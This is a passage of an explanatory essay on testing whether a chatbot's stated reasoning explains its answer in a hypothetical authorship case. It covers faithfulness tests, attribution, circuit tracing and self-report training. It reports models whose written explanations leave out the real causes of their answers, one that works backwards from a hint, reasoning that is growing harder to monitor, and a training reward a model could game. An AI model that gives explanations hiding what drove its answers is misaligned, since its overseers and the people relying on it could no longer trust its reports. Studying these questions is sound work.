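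Ye and colleagues found both kinds of result in three small models. On school arithmetic, corrupting a step reduced the margins of Llama and DeepSeek models by more than 96%. On a set of logic problems, Google's Gemma model got 99% of answers right, but its confidence rose by 52.5% when the researchers corrupted its reasoning, which its accuracy did not reveal. They also found that steps in roughly the last 15 to 30% of a chain added little confidence or reduced it. However, they deleted everything after the corrupted step, so part of the drop in margin may come from the missing text.

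Editing the reasoning may also make the model behave erratically, because the edited text may look unlike anything the model would write. A model may also reach the same answer by another route. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers removed the step "144 = 12 × 12". The examiner should therefore also corrupt both of the model's reasons together, as with edits to the letters. Measuring confidence requires the model's internal scores, which the makers of commercial chatbots may not provide. Without them, the examiner has to run each version many times and count the answers.

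### Changing the reason the model gave

An examiner who cannot edit the model's reasoning can still correct the misspelling "definately" in the letters and run the comparison again. If the model called the misspelling decisive, the examiner should first write down how they expect the result to change, then run the test on many comparisons in which the model gave the same reason.

A second edit, to something not mentioned in the model's explanation, shows how often editing alone changes the answer. Suppose correcting "definately", which the explanation gave as the decisive reason, changes the answer in 12 of 100 comparisons, and correcting another misspelling changes it in 9. The stated reason then accounts for about three changes in 100.

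The examiner can also put "definately" into letters by people who never make that mistake. If the model names the builder for 10 of 100 such letters before the edit and 70 after it, the misspelling is nearly enough by itself to produce that answer. If the misspelling is common, this result would weaken the prosecutor's case, even though the model's stated reason was true.

An edit to the text seldom changes only one thing. Correcting a misspelling also makes the writer seem better educated, and the model may respond to that. The result is easier to interpret when several small edits each remove the misspelling in a different way, for instance by replacing the misspelled word with "certainly".

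### Removing the concept behind a step

With access to the model's internal values, an examiner can try to remove a concept while leaving the letters and the prompt alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal values into features, many of which match recognisable ideas. They ran each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with the model's written reasoning included. They then found the features active in both runs, removed them from the direct run, and measured the effect:

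drop in probability = (probability of the answer before removal) − (probability after removal)

Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, which suggests that the shared features mattered. But overlap between the two runs poorly predicted how much those features mattered. Some important features also corresponded to ideas absent from the written reasoning.

In the letters case, removing features for police suspicion might lower the probability of the builder's name from 0.90 to 0.40, while removing features for misspelling might lower it only to 0.88. This would be strong evidence that the written explanation omitted the main cause. The result would be less clear if both removals had a large effect, because a concept can influence the answer in a different way from the one the text describes. Wang and colleagues studied models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, far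 smaller than a leading chatbot, and used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Tracing a whole chain of such concepts from the prompt to the answer requires more elaborate methods.

### When the model could have guessed

The best evidence in favour of stated reasoning comes from tasks a model cannot do without it. METR gave models maths problems they had repeatedly failed, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decode. METR tested which clues needed written reasoning by asking the models to decode them and reply immediately with a number.

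METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out steps. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and it thought those might be labelling errors of its own. When the clue was easy, the reasoning often left it out. The result is limited because METR firmly told the models to use the clues and accepted reasoning that showed the steps without mentioning where they came from. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that stated reasoning plays no part in producing the answer.

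The detective's remark is an easy clue, which weakens the prosecutor's argument, because a model can repeat a suspect's name without writing out any steps. One of METR's easy clues was a professor's opinion about the answer, and every model it tested could use that clue without reasoning. METR warns that reasoning may be unreliable when a model simply agrees with a user.

Comparing styles may not need written steps either. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that stated reasoning improves results mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and often does little for questions of knowledge or common sense. Recognising a writer's style is probably closer to those questions, unless the prompt asks the model to count dozens of features and calculate a score from them.

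The examiner can check this directly by asking only for a name, with the reasoning trace switched off if the software allows it. Suppose the model names the builder in 90 out of 100 runs with reasoning and 88 out of 100 without it. The model could have given the same answer without the two reasons in the printout, so METR's finding doesn't help the prosecutor. The reasons might still have had some effect in the original run, but the prosecutor would need one of the other tests to show that.

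If the model can name an author only after counting and calculating, the written steps are more likely to show how it reached its answer. An expert could then check the counts one by one. The examiner would still have to repeat the test with the detective's remark in the prompt, because the remark gives the model a way to answer without counting.

A model's reasoning can reveal that it used a clue even when the reasoning doesn't mention the clue. METR had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and 96.2% of those that had not. Gema and colleagues had much less success with opinion questions. Their best automated reader scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

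The difference probably comes from the tasks. When a model gets a very hard maths problem right without a proper derivation, the missing steps are easy to see. An answer about who wrote a letter has no such obvious gap, because a few plausible remarks about style look much the same whether the model compared the texts or copied the detective's suspicion. A linguist could check from the printout whether the two habits are there and how rare they are, but would need the model and the original prompt to find out whether those habits affected the answer.

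## Tracing an output to its inputs and to steps inside the model

An examiner who has the model and the original prompt can use attribution methods, which divide the credit for an answer among the parts of the prompt, and other tools that follow the calculation inside the model from one step to the next. The resulting percentages and diagrams depend on choices the examiner makes, and another competent examiner might choose differently. Jurors could easily mistake these results for direct measurements of the cause.

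### Dividing the credit among the inputs

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. For an AI output, the players are features of the input, such as the misspelling, and the winnings are the model's score for the builder. The examiner chooses a baseline, which is a version of the input to compare the real one with, and adds the real features to it one at a time. A feature's credit is the average change in the score when the examiner adds it, over every possible order of adding the features:

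credit for feature i = sum, over all sets S of the other features, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S have their real values. The exclamation mark means a number is multiplied by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

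Suppose the model scores 1 for the builder if the letters contain both "for the record" and "definately", and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a letter with neither.

| Order of adding | Credit to "for the record" | Credit to "definately" |
|---|---|---|
| "for the record", then "definately" | 0 | 1 |
| "definately", then "for the record" | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Another expert might object that people who complain to a city often begin with "for the record", so the fair comparison is with a letter that already contains the phrase. Against that baseline, the misspelling gets all the credit because it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the phrase gets none. Both experts have calculated correctly and honestly, but they would give the jury different causes.

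The baseline matters even more for the detective's remark about whose emails he was submitting. Suppose the model names the builder in 90 of 100 runs with both the remark and the misspelling, 88 with only the remark, 35 with only the misspelling and 33 with neither. Against a baseline with neither:

credit for the remark = ½ × (88 − 33) + ½ × (90 − 35) = 55 runs

credit for the misspelling = ½ × (35 − 33) + ½ × (90 − 88) = 2 runs

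The remaining 33 runs belong to the baseline. An expert who treated the remark as a fixed part of the prompt would use a baseline of 88 runs, attribute two more to the misspelling, and not list the remark as a cause. The builder's lawyer should therefore ask what the baseline contained before arguing about the percentages.

The formula can also give the same credit in models that behave differently. If either habit alone were enough to make the model name the builder, each would again get 0.5 against a baseline with neither. Correcting the misspelling would not change that model's answer, but a model that needs both habits would no longer name the builder. A juror who heard only that the misspelling "contributed 50%" could not know which would happen.

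Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is a general problem. Their impossibility theorems cover attribution methods whose credits add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output, and whose credits for a sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, both meet these conditions. For models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the score. An individual attribution may still be correct, but an expert cannot rely on the method's mathematical properties to show that it answers the question in the case. Bilodeau and colleagues found that it can be better to define the question exactly and test the model on it directly, as an examiner does by correcting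 the misspelling and running the comparison again.

The computation needed for the full calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a chatbot must be run many times on each because its answers vary. Software usually estimates the credits from a sample of combinations, so an expert should report the sampling error as well as the baseline.

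### Copying internal values from one run to another

Input attribution treats the model as a sealed box. Activation patching opens it, by copying internal values from one run into another. To study the detective's remark, an examiner could proceed as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and save the model's internal values. Suppose the probability of the builder's name is 0.90.
2. Replace the remark with a neutral one of the same length and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.35.
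3. Repeat the neutral run, but at one place in the model overwrite the values with those saved from the original run.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If the probability rises to 0.79:

share restored = (0.79 − 0.35) ÷ (0.90 − 0.35) = 80%

The values at that place can therefore carry most of the remark's effect. The shares for different places do not add up to 100%, because information that passes through ten places in turn may produce a share of 80% at each. The examiner should also patch in the other direction, putting neutral values into the original run. If the probability stays near 0.90, the remark can also affect the answer by another route.

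Because a large model has many places to test, researchers have automated the search for circuits, which are groups of internal parts that perform a task together. However, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes the existing search methods as often slow and subject to approximation errors.

Showing that a model contains information is easier than showing that the model uses it. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from the model's internal values. Ye and colleagues used probes on Google's Gemma model during a task that involved tracking nested brackets. The probes read the nesting depth correctly 82% of the time, yet the model got none of the answers right. An expert might testify that a model "knew" whom the police suspected because a probe could detect this information, but that would not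 by itself show that the information affected the model's answer.

### Turning internal values into readable features

Patching can locate an effect without revealing what the values there represent. Single neurons, the basic units of the network, are often hard to interpret because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

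To untangle the concepts, researchers train a second program to rewrite the internal values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They call these sparse features. Training tries to make the following total as small as possible:

total = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The reconstruction error measures how far the rewritten values are from the originals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty gives a shorter list of active features, which is easier to read but usually matches the original values less well.

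In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a program called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features reproduce the results of certain calculations in the model, so they can replace the neurons that do them. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each piece of text.

A person then labels a feature by reading passages in which it is active, and can easily get the label wrong. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could find such mistakes because they could check the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can list every way of expressing suspicion, so a mistaken label of "police suspicion" would be much harder to catch.

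Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Similarly, an examiner who removed one suspicion feature and saw no change might have left several others in place.

### The steps from Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is a diagram of how active features affect one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues built one in several stages. They ran the prompt through the original model and substituted the transcoder's features for the neurons. They kept the original model's attention patterns, which determine where it looks in the text, and added "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features had failed to reproduce. The result gave exactly the same output as the original model on that one prompt. They then calculated the strength of each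 link:

strength of a link = activity of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later one

A feature with an activity of 2 adds 0.6 to the input of a later feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.3. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers deleted the least influential ones and grouped similar features by hand. The finished graph was a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing features inside that model.

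Lindsey and colleagues used this method on a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

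The researchers got their best evidence by swapping one state's features for another's. They found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the state made a difference to the answer, which a list of active features could not have shown.

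The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path was only part of the explanation. Pan and colleagues review other studies in which models find the intermediate fact in their early layers and use it in later ones, and some in which models skip it. In one of these studies, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed direct shortcuts. An expert who finds a sensible path from the misspelling to the builder's name should therefore also look for a shortcut from the detective's remark.

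### A sum the model explains wrongly

A graph can reveal steps that a model's own account leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation for adding 36 and 59 was the schoolbook method, but Ameisen and colleagues found several paths running in parallel. One combined the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ended in 5. Others estimated the sum at about 92, and together the paths gave 95.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process in training. The researchers could check the model's explanation against the graph, and then check the graph by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit while keeping the sum's approximate size. But suppressing the feature for the final 9 produced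 91, though the same logic predicts 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such neat patterns.

In an example closer to the letters case, Anthropic researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. The builder's lawyer would like to show that the chatbot worked backwards from the detective's suspicion in the same way.

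Lindsey and colleagues also studied something like an expert opinion. They described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model what other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention it. A doctor could recognise pre-eclampsia as a sensible diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders that it had also represented internally.

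The researchers call this a simple textbook case. Another medical prompt gave a less clear result. The model suggested asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain, which helps to distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one condition against the other. An authorship comparison could easily end the same way. The graph might show that features for spelling, tone and suspicion were all linked to the builder's name, but not clearly show how the model weighed them.

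### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is also their own judgement of a method they developed, and it does not measure how many of the satisfying accounts were wrong.

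The replacement model is incomplete. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%, but the replacement, run without error nodes, predicted the same next piece of text as the original on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded easy predictions, so the match on ordinary text may be better. The missing part could include the cause that decided the answer, so an error of 21.7% does not mean that the graph contains 78.3% of the causes.

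Simplifying a graph for a human reader removes more. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence in one graph came from features they had kept, counting everything else as error. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. A diagram that fits on a courtroom screen would probably leave out a lot, so the expert should be able to produce the fuller version.

The 2025 graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, which is a particular problem for the letters case. When the model completed a sentence about "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traced the answer to an earlier "Sally" but could not show why the model had attended to that word. A comparison of letters with emails depends heavily on which passages the model attends to together, so the graph might omit the comparison itself. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen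 and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Unusual text is also hard to trace. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The misspelling "definately" is common enough that the features may represent it adequately. They may do worse with a writer's rarer peculiarities, which a forensic linguist would value most.

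The analysis also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand a successful graph in one to two hours, and that experiments to confirm it take further time. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If the builder's 400 emails average 100 words, the prompt contains 40,000 words before the letters are added. Each graph also explains only one piece of the model's text. At one to two hours each, 200 pieces would take 200 to 400 hours, so an examiner would have to choose a few, such as the start of the builder's name, and justify the choice.

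### Progress and changes of direction in 2026

Other laboratories have used the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, the graphs replicate across several models but explain only a minority of prompts. If the detective used a commercial chatbot, the defence could not apply the software to it without the developer's help, and a graph of some other model would be weak evidence of what happened in his session.

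Researchers have also automated some of the work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the features in a graph and describes them automatically. It was tested on a set of questions like the one about Dallas. For that question, earlier work had found very similar two-step circuits in Claude Haiku and in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives a method for extracting a circuit from a single run, with no replacement model and no patching, and for explaining why the model attends where it does. These methods could reduce the hours an examiner needs, but automatic feature labels need as much checking as human ones.

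Some researchers now doubt that interpretability needs sparse features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, though he calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If this approach succeeds, an examiner could study the model itself rather than a replacement that misses part of it. Specialists disagree about which basic units an explanation should use, which is a reason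 for courts to be cautious.

Leading teams have also become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could make measurable progress on. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to break models down completely into readable parts, but it now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

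That could suit courts better than a complete map of a model would. Lindsey sees a growing need for forensic investigation of unwanted behaviour, and says these investigations often depend on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". The builder's lawyer is asking the same question about the detective's remark. Lindsey also gives a reason not to rely on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

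*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* recounts how, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors investigated why it sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. They used one model to turn internal values into text and another to try to reconstruct the values from that text. This led them to malformed training data. An examiner who only edited prompts might have found out when the Russian appeared, but would have had trouble finding where it came from.

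### When several circuits fit the same answer

Several explanations may fit even a complete set of correct predictions. Suppose again that the model names the builder only when the letters contain both habits. One possible circuit checks for each habit and requires both. Another counts the missing habits and names the builder if the count is zero. The two circuits give the same answer for any letters, so no experiment on the letters can distinguish them. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

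An examiner can look inside the model for a value that represents the count and try changing it. But the examiner must still decide how to divide the model into parts, and different divisions can produce different graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer of the model, a prompt that paired Zagreb with Croatia and then gave Copenhagen produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder merged those steps into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could misrepresent how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement model might have learned a different mechanism even if it reproduced the original's values perfectly.

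Experiments inside the model narrow down the possible circuits but do not settle on one. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the general direction of the effect, so several different circuits could pass the test.

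*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that input attribution, probes, sparse features and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the situations, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

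An examiner in the letters case could start by repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random parameters. If the method still produced a convincing explanation about police suspicion, there would be little reason to trust the original one. The examiner could also write down what each rival explanation predicts before running the next test.

Two explanations are especially important to tell apart. The remark might have led the model straight to the builder's name, or it might have made the model analyze the emails more closely and detect the shared habits. Under either explanation, the model would name the builder less often without the remark, but the prosecutor could defend the comparison much more easily under the second. To test them, the examiner could keep the remark and submit letters that share no unusual habits with the emails. If the model still named the builder just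 as often, closer analysis of shared habits could not be the reason.

An expert can testify that the remark was a cause because removing it reduced the answers naming the builder from 90 in 100 to 35. The expert can do this without knowing which circuit carried the remark's effect. To testify that a particular circuit was the cause, the expert would need to say which alternatives the tests ruled out. That opinion is also expert evidence, so Rule 702 applies to the graph as well as to the chatbot's answer, and the judge would want to know how often such graphs have shown the wrong circuit.

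## Training models to report their own reasoning

Tracing a circuit takes an expert many hours. Asking the model whether the detective's remark influenced its answer would take far less work. Its reply would be a self-report, a model's statement about its own internal states or why it answered as it did. Ordinary models often leave out such influences when they write out their reasoning, so several research groups are trying to train models to give true self-reports.

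As with stated reasoning, nobody can check a model's self-report just by reading it. Researchers therefore set or alter one of the model's internal states, keep the prompt fixed, and test whether the report matches that state.

### Changing the state that the report describes

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine Claude models in this way. Lindsey found the internal pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's internal values just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a thought might be injected into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its internal values. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept and stayed coherent.

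Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the most effective strength and place in the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so it was not simply becoming more agreeable. Sometimes the injected concept affected its answer even when it failed to report the injection. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

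On these figures, a denial means very little. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept was injected, and the model says it detects nothing:

chance of an injection after a denial = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

If a prosecutor told the jury that the model denied being influenced by the detective, that denial would be almost no evidence that it wasn't. In practice the denial could be even weaker evidence, because Lindsey planted single concepts artificially, and a suspicion that the model picks up from a prompt may be harder to report.

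Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on questioning a model about an answer it has already given. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it, and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's internal values from before the inserted word, the model described the word as intentional. This report depended on an earlier internal state but was false, because the model had not generated the word.

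Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal state that it can report. For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand prompts to calculate the internal pattern that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The soccer pattern was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby".

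Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

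Anthropic's summary says that Claude will report what is in this part of its internal state if asked what it is thinking about. That claim is too strong to repeat in court, because the 88% figure measures how often a word reached the top five, not how often the model said it, and the questions called for one-word answers.

Their experiment with Spanish passages is the most relevant to authorship. When the researchers swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model used the passage's language correctly for some tasks while reporting it wrongly.

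Recognising a writer's style may be more like continuing a Spanish passage than naming its language. If so, the chatbot could match the letters to the emails through processes that its self-report does not cover, and its remarks about "definately" would be a guess about how it made the match. Gurnee and colleagues caution that people can't always tell in advance which tasks work this way, so someone would have to test authorship comparisons specifically.

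### Training reports against the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used experiments on a model to teach a copy of it what to report. For the influence of a hint, the method works as follows:

1. Give the original model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and record its answer.
2. Remove the hint, run the question again, and record whether the answer changes and to what.
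3. Show the copy the question with the hint, and ask what would happen if the hint were removed.
4. Adjust the copy's parameters so that the recorded result becomes a more probable reply.
5. Test the copy on new questions.

Training reduces the average of this quantity:

loss = −log(probability that the copy gives to the correct description)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the copy gives the correct description a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

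Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model to predict the results of activation patching. For example, they replaced some of the model's internal values for a sentence about Paris with values from one about Rome, and the copy had to predict whether the model's answer would change from France to Italy. They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make both kinds of prediction about Qwen3-8B. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer changed and what it became.

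| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but the answer changed in about half. Training clearly helped. But Llama predicted 58.1% of Qwen's hint results correctly, so much of the skill must come from learning which questions and hints sway Qwen, which any outsider could do. The 25-point gap is better evidence that a model has some special access to its own workings.

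The skill carried over to new questions of the same kind. But each task had its own trained copy of the model, so these results do not show that a copy trained on hints could explain anything else. "Hint: A" at the end of an exam question is also very different from a detective's remark in a set of 400 emails.

The reliability of a reported influence also depends on how often remarks changed the answer in the test. Suppose a trained copy is right 85% of the time, whether or not a remark changed the answer. If the remark changed the answer in 100 of 200 comparisons, the copy would report an influence 100 times and be right 85 times. If the remark changed the answer in only 20, the copy would report an influence 44 times and be right only 17 times, or 39%. A lawyer should ask how common the influence was in the test before relying on the overall accuracy.

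An examiner who has access to the model can remove the remark and rerun the comparison, which gives better evidence than a prediction of the result. A trained self-report could still help the examiner decide which of many possible influences to test first. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods.

An activation-to-text decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's internal values in words, and it need not be a copy of that model. In Li and colleagues' version, a conversion step fits the values to the decoder's format, and the software inserts them where the decoder would normally receive a word. The decoder then learns from features that already have labels.

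A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the known labels of that model's features that were left out of the training, compared with 40.1 for an untrained copy. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 after the researchers aligned its internal values with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The grader was a language model that agreed with people about 81% of the time.

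The separate decoders did much worse than the trained copy on whole internal states, a kind of input the decoders had not been trained on. The researchers measured how well a description predicted when the internal pattern would be active. The trained copy scored 49.7, Llama-3.1-70B 33.8 and Qwen3-8B 21.1. This evidence suggests that an independent laboratory's decoder would be less accurate than a copy trained by the chatbot's own developer, though the independent decoder might seem more neutral.

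Even an accurate decoder, like a probe, could show that information about police suspicion was present but not that it affected the answer. Reconstructing the internal values from the decoder's text, as in the investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, checks only whether the text preserves the information in them.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding a model whenever its explanation agrees with its behaviour. The model answers and says what was decisive, and a program then changes that factor and runs the model again. The score is 0 if the explanation accounts for what happens and −1 if it does not. Training would maximise:

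usual training score + λ × average consistency score

Here λ is the weight given to consistency. If the model called "definately" decisive but still named the builder after the examiner corrected the spelling, that explanation would score −1.

The position paper does not report a trial of this reward, so there is no success rate to present to a judge and no evidence on whether the skill would carry over. A model can also increase its reward either by changing its explanations to fit its behaviour or by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. For example, a model that always called misspellings decisive, and learned to rely on them, would earn the full reward while becoming worse at identifying authors.

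### Making the answer depend on the written steps

A developer can also try to make the answer depend on whatever reasoning the model writes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call reasoning faithful if the question affects the answer only through the written steps:

probability of the answer, given the question and the reasoning = probability of the answer, given the reasoning alone

An ordinary language model can name the builder based on the detective's remark, without relying on the comparison of the letters. The CASE method discourages this shortcut during training and then partly blocks it.

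Training uses four versions of each example. The first is unchanged, the second keeps the question but supplies reasoning that leads to a different answer, the third adds a misleading cue to the question but keeps the reasoning and answer, and the fourth removes the question. In the last three, training adjusts only how the model produces the answer, so that it learns to follow the reasoning it is given. After training, the model can attend to the question while it writes its reasoning, but the software blocks most or all of that attention while the model writes its answer.

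The researchers tried CASE on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions about science, common sense and logic. They replaced the reasoning with dots, cut it short, substituted reasoning for another answer, and substituted another question. They combined the four results:

faithfulness = fourth root of [F × E × R × (1 − Q)]

F is the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning, and E measures how much the answer depends on reading the reasoning to the end. R is the effect of substituting the reasoning, and Q is the effect of substituting the question.

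Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, CASE scored on average 37% higher than the best competing method in each. This relative gain varied a lot. On the harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 0.565 under the best competitor to 0.650, a gain of 15%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.369 to 0.611, a gain of 66%. Average accuracy stayed at about 75%. The improvement carried over to question sets that the models had not trained on, where CASE averaged 0.650, compared with 0.366 for the untrained models. All of these were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions.

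Blocking attention produced most of the improvement. On the easier science questions, Llama scored 0.165 without CASE, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the blocking alone and 0.646 with both.

CASE would not remove the main problem in the letters case, because the model could still read the detective's remark while writing its reasoning. It could slant its written comparison towards the builder and then name him on that basis. The answer would depend on the written steps, as CASE requires, but those steps would not mention the remark that slanted them. The remark could also affect the answer through the internal values the model formed while writing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the block does not remove these values.

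CASE has a further difficulty with yes-or-no questions, because it leaves the statement under test visible when the model answers. In the letters case, that statement would name the builder. On the common-sense questions, which were yes-or-no, Llama relied on the shortcut more with CASE than without it, as measured by how often substituting another question changed its answer (48.0% of cases with CASE and 38.2% without).

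### When a self-report could count as evidence

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, borrows the legal idea of admissibility to ask when a model's statement about itself could be evidence for what it states. She sets two basic conditions. The statement must refer to the system that makes it, and the state it describes must have helped to produce the statement. A recording of someone saying it is raining fails the second condition, because the words would be the same whatever today's weather.

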